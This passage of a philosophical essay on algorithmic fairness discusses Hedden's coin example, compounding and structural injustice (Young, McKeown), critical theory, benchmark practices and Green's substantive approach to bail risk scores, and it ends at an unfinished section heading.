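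One counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not necessary. Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness, though he allows that violating one may be evidence that something is wrong. He thinks calibration, a separate criterion, probably is necessary, because without it the same score would mean different things for different groups.

Even calibration can conflict with the rule against using group membership. Suppose that the coins had no labels, but the organisers knew that every coin in room A had a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance. They could then give calibrated scores only by judging people by their room. If forced to choose, Hedden would rather give up that rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Lily Hu's objection that an imperfect score cannot be calibrated for every group that a person belongs to.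 A score might mean the same for women as for men, but something different for women over 60.

*People are not coins*, a response to Hedden by four philosophers and computer scientists, holds that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints, as one of the four summarises it (Hertweck 2023). Hedden accepts that his rooms of coin-holders are unrealistic, since nobody has a history of oppression for being in room A. His example is still a counterexample to any criterion that is supposed to hold for every group. But a critic could make a more modest claim that the example does not refute, such as that error rates should be equal between groups when one has suffered serious injustice.

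### Whether the two sides disagree

Hedden distinguishes an unfair predictor from a fair one that is used unjustly. Suppose the organisers jail everyone whose coin they predict will land heads. This would be outrageous, and people in room B whose coins land tails would be more likely to go to jail than their counterparts in room A. On Hedden's view, it is unjust to jail people over a coin, but the predictions are still fair because the organisers only read the coins' labels.

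Hedden compares predictors with congestion charges, which reduce traffic but take a larger share of a poor driver's income. He thinks it would be better to keep the simple charge and cut income tax for low earners than to exempt poorer drivers, so that each policy is used for what it does well. Likewise, a government might leave an accurate predictor alone and change the threshold for acting on its scores, or the social conditions that produce them.

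All this is close to what the critics say. Hedden agrees that a fair predictor can serve terrible purposes and that there is sometimes good reason to abandon one. Selbst and colleagues could agree that reading the labels does not discriminate between rooms, but refuse to call it fair without knowing what would happen to the people. To that extent, Hedden is assessing whether predictions treat individuals differently because of their group, while the critics are assessing what an institution does to people.

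They differ over whether the predictor should be assessed separately from its use, and here Hedden has the better case. If the organisers added 0.1 to the score of everyone in room A, anyone could identify and remove the fault without knowing what the scores were for. A developer who waited for a complete account of the institution before fixing the fault would be wasting time.

The critics have a stronger case about what happens after a model passes a fairness test. A city that sets a congestion charge may have no power over income tax. Similarly, as Hedden acknowledges, a company selling a predictor often cannot control how its clients use it. He leaves open what such a company should do if the consequences are bad. A vendor could therefore use his distinction to claim that its product is fair and that any injustice is the client's responsibility, while the client points to the vendor's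 certificate. Selbst and colleagues worry that the label "fair" encourages people to adopt software without checking whether it suits their own setting. Hedden's argument does not support using the label that way, but the mistake would be easy to make.

### Two cities with the same error rates

We can test both views by imagining two cities. The police in both use the same model, which sends patrols wherever past records show the most crime. The error rates are also the same, with police stopping 10% of innocent residents in the northern district each year and 5% elsewhere. In the first city, the north has a busy railway station and many bars, whose crowds attract thieves. In the second, officials once confined a minority to the north, banks refused to lend there, and the schools and employers that remained offered little.

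No fairness metric can distinguish these cities, yet the second seems worse. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a gap in a model's performance matters more when the worse-off group already suffers greater injustice. Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar and philosopher, instead appeals to what she calls compounding injustice. When we deal with victims of an injustice, she argues, we have a moral reason not to carry it forward or extend it to another part of their lives. A bank compounds an injustice if it refuses someone a loan because discrimination has kept her family poor, even if it correctly predicts her chance of repaying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hellman thinks other reasons can outweigh this one. The police in the second city might be right to patrol the north if that prevented many murders.

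Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, argue that Hellman's idea misses a distinction. They compare a model based on past crime records with a camera system, spread evenly across a city, that directs officers to violent crimes someone has just reported. If segregation has concentrated crime in minority neighbourhoods, both systems will send more police there, which will burden innocent residents. Both therefore compound the injustice, but the cameras seem less unfair, even if the police demand stronger evidence from the crime records so that the two systems wrongly target people equally often.

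They attribute the difference to how each kind of evidence depends on injustice. They propose testing whether the evidence would still be a good guide to the outcome in a similar world without the relevant injustice. To apply the test, we identify what makes the evidence informative, check whether this is part of an injustice, and if so imagine removing it. If nobody had ever segregated the city, a camera would still show who committed a crime, but past crime in a district that is now segregated might no longer predict future crime there.

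Crime records pass the test in the first imaginary city, because crowds would attract thieves in a just society too, but they fail it in the second. Loi and colleagues recommend more caution about using evidence like the second city's records to punish or restrict people, though they do not conclude that the police should ignore it. They see its origin in injustice as an extra reason to use it to help those people. For example, the second city could use the records to decide where to improve street lighting or pay for community mediation.

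They apply the same reasoning to a scarce drug that works less well for some patients.

| Why the patient is likely to benefit less | Would this still predict less benefit in a just world? | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A genetic variant affects how the body processes the drug | Yes | Take it into account in allocating the drug |
| The patient has diabetes, partly because of poor access to healthy food and care | Yes, though fewer people would have diabetes | Take it into account, and tackle the causes of diabetes |
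| The patient has unstable housing and misses appointments | No | Provide the drug with transport or housing support |

The test is most convincing in comparing the last two patients, because it identifies the case in which a hospital can do something about the obstacle. The camera example is less convincing. An innocent resident whom officers wrongly stop may not care whether the officers relied on a camera or a crime record, and a reader who doesn't share the intuition that cameras are fairer has little reason to accept an explanation of that intuition. Someone must also decide which injustices to imagine away and what the world would be like without them. Loi and colleagues reply that we need only reasonable confidence, which seems attainable for a camera but harder to reach for a person's criminal record.

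The test also misses a kind of fault that has already done harm. Hospitals used predicted spending as evidence of which patients needed extra care. In a just world, spending would be better evidence of illness, because Black patients would receive as much care as equally ill white patients. Predicted spending therefore passes the test. The problem came to light through asking whether spending was a good guide to illness in the actual world, a simpler question that Loi and colleagues also want us to ask.

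Hedden and his critics can both keep their positions despite the example of the two cities. Hedden can say that the police have the same predictor in both cities and that acting on it is worse in the second. But his distinction between a predictor and its use leaves out whether a score is accurate because of injustice. That is a fact about the society that produced the data. It is true before anyone uses the score, and no one could discover it by examining the model.

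### Diagnostics and constraints

On a middle position, a fairness metric is a sign that may call for investigation. Narayanan, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt hold that a metric can at best alert us to discrimination in the whole system, and that developers should never treat it as a constraint to satisfy. Fleisher makes this idea more precise in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, arguing that a metric provides evidence whose strength depends on what else we know. He denies that satisfying a metric is necessary or sufficient for fairness, so on his view an auditor cannot call a model unfair just because it fails a metric, and a developer cannot call a model fair just because it was trained to satisfy one.

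Passing a calibration test is often weak evidence of fairness, because ordinary training for accuracy tends to produce calibrated scores. A gap in false positive rates can be equally weak evidence of unfairness. If an auditor already knows that base rates differ and that the model is equally precise for both groups, she can infer from Chouldechova's identity that the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. She therefore learns little from a gap about whether the developers treated the groups differently, although it may lead her to ask why the base rates differ. In Hedden's rooms, the gaps are no evidence of unfairness, because we know how the organisers assigned the coins.

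The rooms also show what can go wrong when a metric becomes a constraint. The organisers are wrong about 20% of people in room A and 40% in room B. They cannot do better in room B, because the labels are the best information available. To equalise the error rates, they would have to predict tails for eight of the twelve people in room A whose coins are labelled 0.75. That would double the errors in room A without helping anyone in room B.

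Hedden can accept this position, since he allows that a violated criterion may be evidence of unfairness, and so can most of his critics. The practical drawback is that someone has to interpret the evidence, and if that person works for the vendor, they may find an innocent explanation for every worrying gap. A regulator can check a fixed limit without trusting the vendor's account of itself.

US employment law deals with this by shifting the burden of explanation when a test's results look suspicious. An employer whose test fails the four-fifths rule may have to justify it. But an applicant who has never seen how the test works will find it hard to identify a less discriminatory alternative.

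## The critical-theory case for a wider analysis

Critical theorists think an analysis of unfairness has to cover the society around a test, because much of the unfairness starts there. Even if an applicant found a less discriminatory test, these theorists would still ask why thousands of people have to compete for one job, and why the employer alone decides what makes someone good at it.

### Two kinds of theory

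The name "critical theory" comes from Max Horkheimer's *Traditional and Critical Theory*, a 1937 essay published in English in 1972. Horkheimer directed the Institute for Social Research, the home of the Frankfurt School of philosophers and social scientists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Max Horkheimer*, his 1930s writings largely shaped the school's methods.

For Horkheimer, a traditional theory is a set of connected statements that researchers test against facts. A psychologist who studies which games predict a worker's performance is doing traditional theory, and so is a fairness researcher who checks whether the predictions are wrong more often for women. Horkheimer thought a better society would also need this kind of work and should develop it as fully as possible. But he objected that researchers treated the origin of their problems, and the use other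 people made of their results, as outside their science.

A critical theory studies society itself. For Horkheimer, its aim is "not simply to eliminate one or other abuse", because he saw such abuses as necessarily connected with the way people have organised society. He also distrusted words such as "useful" and "productive" in their ordinary sense. A developer who trains a filter to find productive workers accepts the employer's definition of productivity, whereas a critical theorist would examine whose interests it serves.

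According to the philosopher James Bohman, Horkheimer expected a critical theory to explain what is wrong with a society, identify who could change it, and justify the standard by which it judges. In his 1937 essay, Horkheimer did the first of these most fully, arguing that production served powerful individuals more than the community, and that people mistook this arrangement, which their own work sustained, for a force of nature.

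Horkheimer was less certain about who could change society. Marx had expected the working class to do so, but Horkheimer thought that workers' experience of injustice did not guarantee that they understood its causes, and that a theorist might have to oppose them for a time. He also wrote that there are "no general criteria for judging the critical theory as a whole". As a standard, he offered only a concern to abolish injustice, which does not help when people disagree about what is unjust.

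### The missing standard

The philosopher Nancy Fraser made this kind of objection to Foucault in her 1981 essay *Foucault on Modern Power*. She thought he had described very well how institutions shape people through norms and records. But she argued that he had set aside the liberal language of rights and legitimacy without replacing it, so he could not explain why anyone should resist domination rather than submit to it.

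A hiring filter compares people with a norm and records how far they are from it. So does a nurse who weighs babies to find the ones who are not growing. An analyst who says only that both are exercises of power has given no reason to object to the filter but not to the nurse.

Foucault's defenders can reply that he wanted to show that present arrangements are not inevitable, which is worth knowing whether or not those arrangements are bad. Late in life, he also distinguished ordinary power relations, in which people can push back, from domination, in which they hardly can. By that test, we could object to a filter that applicants can neither avoid nor challenge. But the test assumes that people ought to be able to push back, which is the sort of principle Fraser said Foucault needed.

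Horkheimer instead suggested taking a society's own ideals, such as free competition and fair exchange, and following their implications until they conflict with how the society works. Suppose an employer says that it hires on merit, and a critic shows that its hiring games mainly reward resemblance to current staff. The critic does not need to defend a new principle, because the employer has already accepted the one it breaks. The method is of little use against an employer that admits to preferring people like its own staff.

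Rosalie Waelen, a philosopher of technology, argues in *Why AI Ethics Is a Critical Theory* (2022) that people who work on AI ethics already share a suitable standard. Published AI guidelines list principles such as transparency, privacy and autonomy. In her view, these principles all concern power, since they either protect people from control by others or help them act for themselves. Because the field also tries to change practice, she counts it as a critical theory and thinks it should analyse power openly.

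Waelen's argument works well for a principle like transparency. An applicant who can see how a vendor calculated her score is better able to contest it. But a list of principles does not explain why the vendor has so much control over the applicant. A company could also adopt every principle on the list to make its screening run more smoothly, and Horkheimer denied that critical theory aims at "the better functioning of any element in the structure". Waelen has a good answer to Fraser's question about standards, but AI ethics would need to explain much more to meet Horkheimer's description.

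### Conditions and culprits

A more specific argument for a wider analysis comes from American law. In *Legitimizing Racial Discrimination through Antidiscrimination Law* (1978), the legal scholar Alan Freeman contrasted two ways of understanding discrimination. From the victim's perspective, discrimination is a set of conditions, including a lack of jobs, money and housing, and the experience of always being seen as a member of a group. It ends when those conditions end. From the perpetrator's perspective, discrimination is something particular people do to others, and it ends when they stop.

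Freeman argued that the US Supreme Court had mostly taken the perpetrator's perspective, which relies on the ideas of fault and causation. The idea of fault limits guilt to a few people, so everyone else can regard themselves as innocent and resent any demand to help put things right. Victims must also prove causation by showing which of their disadvantages a guilty person produced. Courts treat their other disadvantages as accidents or as the work of people long dead.

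Freeman's main example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Court ruled against segregated schools. He thought the decision's text could support a right to an integrated education or to equally good schools. But in later practice, Black children gained only the right to attend schools that officials had not segregated on purpose.

Suppose that unemployment in a city is 15% among Black residents and 5% among white residents, and that a biased hiring filter accounts for two of the ten percentage points between them. If a court orders employers to correct the filter, it has remedied the violation completely, but from the victim's perspective the other eight points remain.

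Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, claims that work on fairness in computing has taken over these habits. Her argument has roughly this form.

1. Discrimination, as its victims experience it, is a set of conditions with many causes.
2. Courts usually look for a blameworthy act with a traceable effect, and they correct only that effect.
3. Fairness researchers usually look for a faulty dataset, design choice or algorithm with a measurable effect, and they correct only that effect.
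4. So fairness researchers, like the courts, can succeed by their own standards while most of the conditions remain.

One objection to the third step is that fairness metrics do not involve blame. An employer can fail the four-fifths rule without anyone having meant harm. Hoffmann accepts that many researchers look for unintended bias, but says they have merely replaced "bad actors" with "bad data" or "bad algorithms". In Freeman's terms, they have dropped fault but kept causation. This seems to describe most audits accurately, since they have to connect a gap to the tool under test.

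It is harder to establish whether the field inherited this habit from the law, but the argument above does not depend on it. Weinberg describes some of the history. Debates about hiring and school tests in the 1960s and 1970s led researchers to define fairness between groups mathematically, and to discover that some of their definitions conflicted. When civil rights and feminist activists later challenged the way insurers sorted customers by risk, the industry presented fairness as a technical matter of accurate prediction, which helped it avoid regulation. Several modern metrics, such as "disparate impact", also take their names from US discrimination law. But computer scientists might have looked for separate, measurable faults anyway, because such faults are easier to find and correct.

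The conclusion is only that success *can* leave most conditions in place. In the health program studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, correcting the target would not have made it easier for Black patients to reach a clinic or take time off work. This is a reason to do more in addition to correcting the target. Hoffmann herself says that the limits she describes are not absolute.

Hoffmann also criticises the usual focus on one dimension of disadvantage at a time, as Crenshaw did, and on a short list of goods, mainly rights, opportunities and resources. Even if two groups face the same rate of wrong decisions, people with money and free time can contest them more easily. Some injuries involve no loss of these goods. Hoffmann cites Safiya Noble's account of the degrading results that Google once returned for the search "black girls", and doubts that an apology or compensation can repair an attack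 on someone's dignity.

### Sandy looks for a flat

Freeman's contrast leaves open whether a condition can be unjust if nobody caused it by acting wrongly. The political theorist Iris Marion Young (2003) argues in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* that it can. Her example is an imaginary woman called Sandy, a white single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall.

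A developer buys Sandy's run-down building to convert it into flats for sale. She spends more than three hours a day on buses to and from her job at a mall, so she looks for a flat closer to work. An agent goes out of his way to help her, but few flats are near the mall, and most of those she can afford are on the other side of the city. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work and spends her savings on the down payment for a car. The landlord then asks for a deposit of three months' rent, which is normal in the area. She does not have it and may become homeless.

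The argument has five steps.

1. Sandy and many people like her cannot get decent housing, although they work and follow the rules.
2. This is the predictable result of how people plan, finance, build and sell housing, so it is not bad luck like being struck by lightning.
3. When social arrangements predictably deprive people of something so basic, those people suffer an injustice.
4. None of the people Sandy dealt with wronged her.
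5. So there can be injustice without a wrongdoer.

Young calls this structural injustice. She defines a structure as the relations between social positions, such as tenant and landlord, together with the rules, resources and physical surroundings that limit what people in each position can do. Planners decided years ago where to put the roads and railway lines that now restrict Sandy's search. Many families move to the suburbs for the better schools, and in doing so they unintentionally help to make the suburban schools better and the city's worse.

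The argument depends most on its third step, which Young openly says she assumes. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that any outcome is just if people acquired what they have justly and exchange it freely, so he would call Sandy merely unfortunate. The Blog of the APA's *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025) gives a reason to disagree: Sandy lives in an affluent society where other people benefit from the practices that put her in danger. A reader who thinks a rich society owes its members secure housing will accept the third step, but the story alone will not persuade anyone who denies it.

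### Five employers and one filter

We can build a similar case in which every employer passes every test of fairness. Suppose a city has five large employers, and 10,000 suitable people apply to all five. The employers buy the same filter from one vendor. It wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants, a lower rate than any rival product's.

Suppose also that the share of suitable applicants is the same for every combination of race and sex, and that the filter's mistakes are equally common in each. Because the base rates are equal, the impossibility theorems do not apply, and the filter can satisfy all the usual metrics at once. The people it misclassifies share only an unusual pattern of answers.

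Maya is one of them. All five employers reject her for the same reason, because they use the same filter. This happens even though the vendor tested its product honestly, the employers chose the most accurate one available, and the recruiters were polite. The table shows how many people are in her position and what would happen if the employers used filters whose mistakes were unrelated.

| | Suitable people each employer wrongly rejects | Suitable people all five reject |
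|---|---|---|
| One shared filter that misses 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Five unrelated filters that each miss 10% | 1,000 | Fewer than 1 on average |
| Five unrelated filters that each miss 20% | 2,000 | About 3 |

The numbers in the last column come from multiplying the miss rates. If five unrelated filters each miss 10% of suitable people, the chance that all five reject a suitable person is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Even if each filter misses 20%, the chance is 0.2⁵, or about three in 10,000. Real filters are neither identical nor completely unrelated, so the true figures would lie somewhere in between.

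An audit of any one employer would give the same results in the first two rows. The last row shows why the arrangement might persist. The city would have far fewer people like Maya if the employers used worse but more varied filters. But each employer would then overlook twice as many good applicants, so none of them has a reason to switch alone.

Employers rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have done, so they may overlook good workers for years. An economist might argue that an employer has a reason to use a different filter, because it could then hire the good workers everyone else has overlooked, but this would be true only if the employer knew those workers existed.

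Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) reach a similar result in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, using the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a narrow place people have to pass through to reach opportunities. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and on how strictly it excludes those who fail. Its legitimacy depends on how well its owner can justify it.

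Jain and colleagues use a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a society gives all its wealth and esteem to warriors and chooses them by a contest at age sixteen. They think that even if the society trained every child equally well from birth, a child with a gift for writing or craft could still complain, because there is only one way to succeed. A severe bottleneck can therefore violate equal opportunity even if it is legitimate, and the remedy is to open other routes. In Maya's city, this might mean that each employer interviews some applicants whom the filter rejected.

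### Who has to act

If nobody wronged Sandy or Maya, it is unclear who should help them. Young thinks we usually assign responsibility on a "liability model", which requires a causal connection between a particular agent and a particular harm. We cannot apply this model to Sandy, because no one can show that any particular buyer's purchase of a city flat led her landlord to sell. People then tend to conclude that her situation is a misfortune and that they have no obligation to do anything about it.

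Instead of liability, Young proposes a political responsibility that people share because they take part in the processes that produce the injustice. *Responsibility for structural injustice* (Goodin and Barry, 2021) describes her view of this responsibility as mostly a duty to remedy the injustice in future. People fulfil it by acting together, for instance by campaigning to change the law. What each person should do depends on their connection to the injustice, their power over it, the privileges they get from it and their interest in ending it. In Maya's city, the employers and the vendor have power, the applicants who got the jobs have a privilege, and Maya has an interest.

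Many readers have worried that if everyone shares a responsibility, no one will feel bound by it. Each employer can agree that the city has a problem and wait for the other four to act. Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's last book, objected to separating responsibility from blame so sharply. She argued that if people never become guilty for ignoring a duty to act, they can go on ignoring it forever. Young could accept that someone who does nothing for years deserves criticism, but she thought that accusations of guilt make people defensive and so hinder joint action. This psychological claim may be true of only some people.

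In *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice* (2024), the political theorist Maeve McKeown offers a better answer, because she names some of the people who have to act. She retells Sandy's story with more attention to power. The landlord can sell the building because the state protects his property through an elaborate system of law. His position also gives him an interest in keeping the housing market as it is. Sandy has an interest in changing it, but her more urgent interest is in seeming like a good tenant. If she campaigned for tenants' rights, future landlords might hear that she was difficult.

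None of this forces anyone to behave in a certain way. A landlord could work with a tenants' association, though it might cost him money. McKeown argues that powerful agents have more "elbow room" than others because they have more resources and more capacity to change the structure. On this basis, she distinguishes three types of structural injustice.

| Type | What defines it | Example | Possible version in hiring |
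|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | No one intends it, and no agent has the power to change it | Many people's ordinary emissions add up to climate change | Hundreds of small firms happen to buy similar filters, and nobody knows that the same people fail them all |
| Avoidable | Powerful agents could change it and do not | Rich states could end homelessness | A dominant vendor learns about people like Maya and does nothing |
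| Deliberate | Powerful agents keep it going for their own gain | Multinational companies threaten to leave countries that raise garment workers' pay | The vendor lobbies against a law that would give rejected applicants an interview |

McKeown holds that in the second and third types, the powerful agents have a moral responsibility to act, on top of the political responsibility they share with everyone else. So she would not accept the fourth step of Young's argument without looking more closely at what governments and large property owners could have done.

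An arrangement can change type as people learn about it. The company that made the health program may not have known at first that its target put Black patients at a disadvantage. Once the company had confirmed this with its own records, leaving the target alone would have been an avoidable injustice, because the company could change it.

Vittorio Bufacchi objects that McKeown never defines injustice and does not analyse intention closely enough, although her category of "deliberate structural injustice" depends on intention. Sankaran (2021), in *"Structural Injustice" as an analytical tool*, uses "structural" for injustices that we cannot attribute to particular actions by bad actors, which would make McKeown's term a contradiction. McKeown could reply that a company may exploit and protect a structure that it did not create. On this reading, a garment company that lobbies is guilty of the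 lobbying, but if it stopped, its workers would still be poor and other companies would still be free to move.

### Benchmarks as a structural injustice

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) apply both Young and McKeown to how AI developers test their models. Public leaderboards rank models by benchmark score, and a high place brings a laboratory citations, customers and trust.

Many benchmarks are poor measures. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a disputed definition of the ability they were meant to measure, or no definition. Kraft and two colleagues had also examined 20 sets of questions and found that several overrepresented men and Western places. A developer who wants a high score on such a test has little reason to pay for data about other regions.

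They connect these faults to four of what Young called the five "faces" of oppression, leaving out violence.

| Face of oppression | Meaning | How it appears in benchmarking |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | One group gains from another's efforts | Researchers everywhere work to raise scores, and rich laboratories turn the improvements into products |
| Marginalisation | Exclusion from useful participation | Groups without expensive computers cannot compete, and work on less common languages gets little notice |
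| Powerlessness | Taking part without a say in the terms | Researchers and users have to rely on scores they cannot easily check or contest |
| Cultural imperialism | Treating one group's outlook as the norm | Facts that matter in the West stand for knowledge of the world |

Branford and Kraft conclude that this is an avoidable structural injustice. Nobody set up the system to do harm, and they assume that most researchers want good tests. But the well-funded laboratories benefit from the system, can no longer claim ignorance, and could change it. They therefore bear more responsibility than others, though the whole field shares some.

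The evidence that many benchmarks are badly made is strong, but the evidence of oppression is weaker because the paper does not report how many researchers left a subject or lost funding as a result of a leaderboard. The paper also has to broaden Young's idea of powerlessness considerably to include university researchers. Young had in mind workers who take orders and get little respect, which fits the people who write and label test questions for low pay. Branford and Kraft acknowledge that university researchers look more like the professionals she contrasted with those workers. A professor who dislikes a leaderboard has lost some control over her work, but grouping her with the labellers makes their situation seem less serious than it is.

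Some of the conduct at issue can be criticised on the liability model, without a structural explanation. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, but its role became public only when it announced its o3 model's high score. Its promise not to train on the questions was only verbal. Meta's former chief AI scientist said that the company's results for Llama 4 had been "fudged a little bit". The structural analysis also explains why a laboratory would be tempted to act this way, and why punishing one laboratory might not stop the next from doing the same.

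Whether something is "avoidable" also depends on who is acting. A laboratory that stopped publishing its scores would lose attention to its rivals, much as an employer that gave up the best filter would lose good applicants. The largest laboratories could change the system by acting together, and a government could change it by requiring other kinds of evidence. Branford and Kraft want regulators to provide places where the people affected by a machine-learning system can debate and contest how developers evaluate it.

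### Whether a structural claim can fail

Critics of critical theory often complain that nothing could count against it. Horkheimer invites this complaint when he writes that the theory is "not a storehouse of hypotheses on the course of particular events". He allows that political victory or defeat is vaguely like the success or failure of a hypothesis, but a movement can win or lose regardless of whether its analysis is right.

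In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft count a laboratory's neglect of a less common language as marginalisation, but they also warn that a laboratory that includes one may be doing so to reach new markets or to make its model look more general. Both descriptions may be accurate, but without further detail, someone who held both would never have to admit a mistake, whatever laboratories did.

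They do supply some of the detail. They care about whether speakers of the language can set their own standard of success, for instance by deciding which answers are harmful. An outsider could check this. If a group of speakers rejected a laboratory's test, and the laboratory adopted the speakers' own test and used the results to decide which model to release, the charge would be false in that case.

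Evidence could also show that structural claims about Sandy and Maya are false. Young says that nobody can trace Sandy's eviction to a particular purchase, but researchers can still compare cities. She notes that many European countries do more than the United States to make up for failures in the housing market, although they too have people in Sandy's position. If cities with such policies had just as many people in that position as cities without them, that would count against her explanation. In Maya's case, researchers could count the suitable people rejected by every employer and compare cities that have one main vendor with cities that have several. The count would be a kind of fairness metric for a whole labour market instead of one model.

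### What a liberal can accept

Much of this argument does not need critical theory. Young starts from the liberal philosopher John Rawls's view that justice is about the basic structure of society, meaning the way its main institutions distribute rights, duties and advantages. Jain and colleagues rely only on equal opportunity. Wilfried Hinsch, writing about statistical discrimination, requires that a selection procedure impose proportionate burdens on individuals and fit into a just overall distribution of benefits and burdens. An employer could not show that its procedure meets both requirements from its error rates alone.

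| Conclusion | Are liberal premises enough? |
|---|---|
| A filter that passes every metric can be part of an unjust labour market | Yes, because equal opportunity depends on all the jobs open to a person |
| A vendor or government that could easily open another route should do so | Yes, for liberals who accept duties to prevent serious harm at a reasonable cost |
| Society owes Sandy housing although no one wronged her | Yes for followers of Rawls, no for libertarians |
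| Applicants who accept their low scores misunderstand their own interests | No, this also needs evidence about how they came to accept them |
| Employers should not be free to define merit by what is profitable | Only in part, since liberals allow some limits on what employers may reward |
| Reform will fail while the economy keeps its present form | No, this needs a theory of how the economy produces the injustice |

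Hoffmann's point about dignity is less foreign to liberalism than she suggests. Rawls counted the social conditions of self-respect among the most important goods that a society distributes, so his followers also have a reason to object to degrading search results. They would disagree with Hoffmann's aim of dismantling the processes that rank people as better and worse off, if this means more than making the ranks fair and open to all. A liberal can accept a society in which surgeons have more money and esteem than porters, as long as everyone has a fair chance to become a surgeon and the porters also benefit.

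The claim in the last row of the table most clearly separates Horkheimer from liberal reformers. When he called abuses "necessarily connected" with the organisation of society, he implied that they would return in some form after each reform. Experience so far gives this view only limited support. Amsterdam dropped a biased model and went back to biased caseworkers, as he would expect. But commercial face-analysis programs became much more accurate for darker-skinned women after an outside audit, without any reorganisation of the economy.

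## How wider studies are done, and the case for narrower ones

A fairness researcher who accepts the critical theorists' argument could study the people in charge instead of the people they judge, look outside the decision for the source of a disparity, or ask the people affected to set the standard. Researchers have tried all three, mostly in studies of bail and credit.

### A risk score for judges

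Laura Nader argued for studying up in "Up the Anthropologist", a 1972 essay that opened the collection *Reinventing Anthropology*. The reviews were mixed at the time, but Nader writes that anthropologists now examine power in every direction.

Chelsea Barabas and colleagues brought the idea to fairness research in *Studying up* (2020), which concerns the risk scores that American courts consult before trial. Many of these scores estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date, or "failure to appear". Barabas also helped build a score for judges, which MIT Media Lab's *Judicial Risk Assessment* describes as a "speculative project". The score estimates how likely a judge is to jail someone unlawfully before trial, which the team called "failure to adhere" to the US Constitution.

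*The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process* explains how the team defined a failure and collected data on judges. In the jurisdiction the team studied, a judge must set bail within 24 hours of an arrest. If the defendant can't pay and is still in jail 24 hours later, the judge must review the decision. The team therefore recorded a failure whenever someone stayed in jail on unaffordable bail for more than 48 hours. Courts record personal details such as age, marital status and education for defendants but not for judges, so the team looked up the judges' details online.

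The best model had an AUC of 79%. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case that ended in failure than to one that did not, so guessing would achieve 50%. The team compared the 79% with an AUC of 66.4% for the Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial score, and an accuracy of 65% for COMPAS. But accuracy and AUC are different measures, and the models predict different events, so the figures do not show that judges are more predictable than defendants.

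The score also has some of the faults of the scores it imitates. Long detention is only a proxy for a breach of the Constitution, because a judge who reviews the case properly and keeps the same bail still counts as having failed. A judge who sees poorer defendants would probably score worse than an equally strict colleague elsewhere. Judges could fairly object to both faults, and defendants can make similar objections to the scores that judges use on them. The project makes that point well, though it doesn't explain why judges set bail that people cannot pay.

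To learn how risk scores affect decisions, researchers have to study how judges work. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that judges in pretrial hearings cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, which helped them deal with heavy caseloads, competing legal duties and public scrutiny. In Kentucky, by contrast, Albright found that official advice let judges be lenient with less risk of blame. Both findings make sense if judges use scores partly to protect themselves. The effect on defendants would then depend on which decision is riskier for the judge, and an audit of the score's error rates would not show this.

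### Changing what surrounds a decision

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) starts from the conflict between equal error rates and equal precision. He calls ordinary fairness research "formal" because it examines only the point of decision. His "substantive" alternative has three steps.

1. Ask whether a disparity in the data reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, the usual fairness methods are suitable.
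2. If either answer is yes, look for reforms that would reduce the disparity itself, or reduce the harm to people who get an unfavourable decision.
3. Only then consider whether an algorithm could help with those reforms.

Green applies the steps to bail. He accepts that Black defendants in the US reoffend at higher rates than white defendants, and that biased arrest records don't explain the whole difference. He attributes the difference to past and present discrimination. To reduce it, he suggests wider access to education, welfare and affordable housing. Research has linked all three to lower crime.

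Courts could reduce the harm by detaining fewer people, or by responding to high risk with practical support. Green cites several jurisdictions that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Algorithms would have a supporting role, such as helping to clear old criminal records.

An invented example can test his claim that these reforms escape the conflict. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each of two groups, and that 50% of group A and 20% of group B would reoffend. In both groups, 60% of people with a high score would reoffend, and 40% of reoffenders do not get a high score. By Chouldechova's identity, the false positive rate is 40% in group A and 10% in group B, so 200 people in group A and 80 in group B who would not reoffend have a high score. Suppose each of these people spends 20 days in jail.

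| | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Days in jail for false positives, A | Days in jail for false positives, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present situation | 40% | 10% | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| Reoffending in group A falls to 20% | 10% | 10% | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Each person spends one day in jail | 40% | 10% | 200 | 80 |

Reducing the disparity removes the conflict completely only when the two groups reoffend at the same rate. If reoffending in group A fell to 35%, a gap of about 12 percentage points would remain. Shorter detention leaves the gap in rates unchanged but makes it matter much less. Green partly concedes this when he writes that without such harms the conflict would not arise "or, at least, would not be so concerning".

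"Escape" is too strong a word for what a court can do soon, because better schools and housing may take decades to change reoffending rates, and until then someone has to choose a cut-off. Support programmes could also bring the conflict back. If a high score earned a defendant one of a limited number of places on a job scheme, people wrongly given low scores would lose out, and the court would again have to decide which mistakes to equalise. Even so, Green's steps point to options that comparing error rates would not reveal.

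The first step may be the hardest. Green admits that supporters of formal methods tend to answer no to both of its questions, even about bail. He wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant say in the answers because he thinks they are usually better at recognising social hierarchies.

### Eighteen people and a credit model

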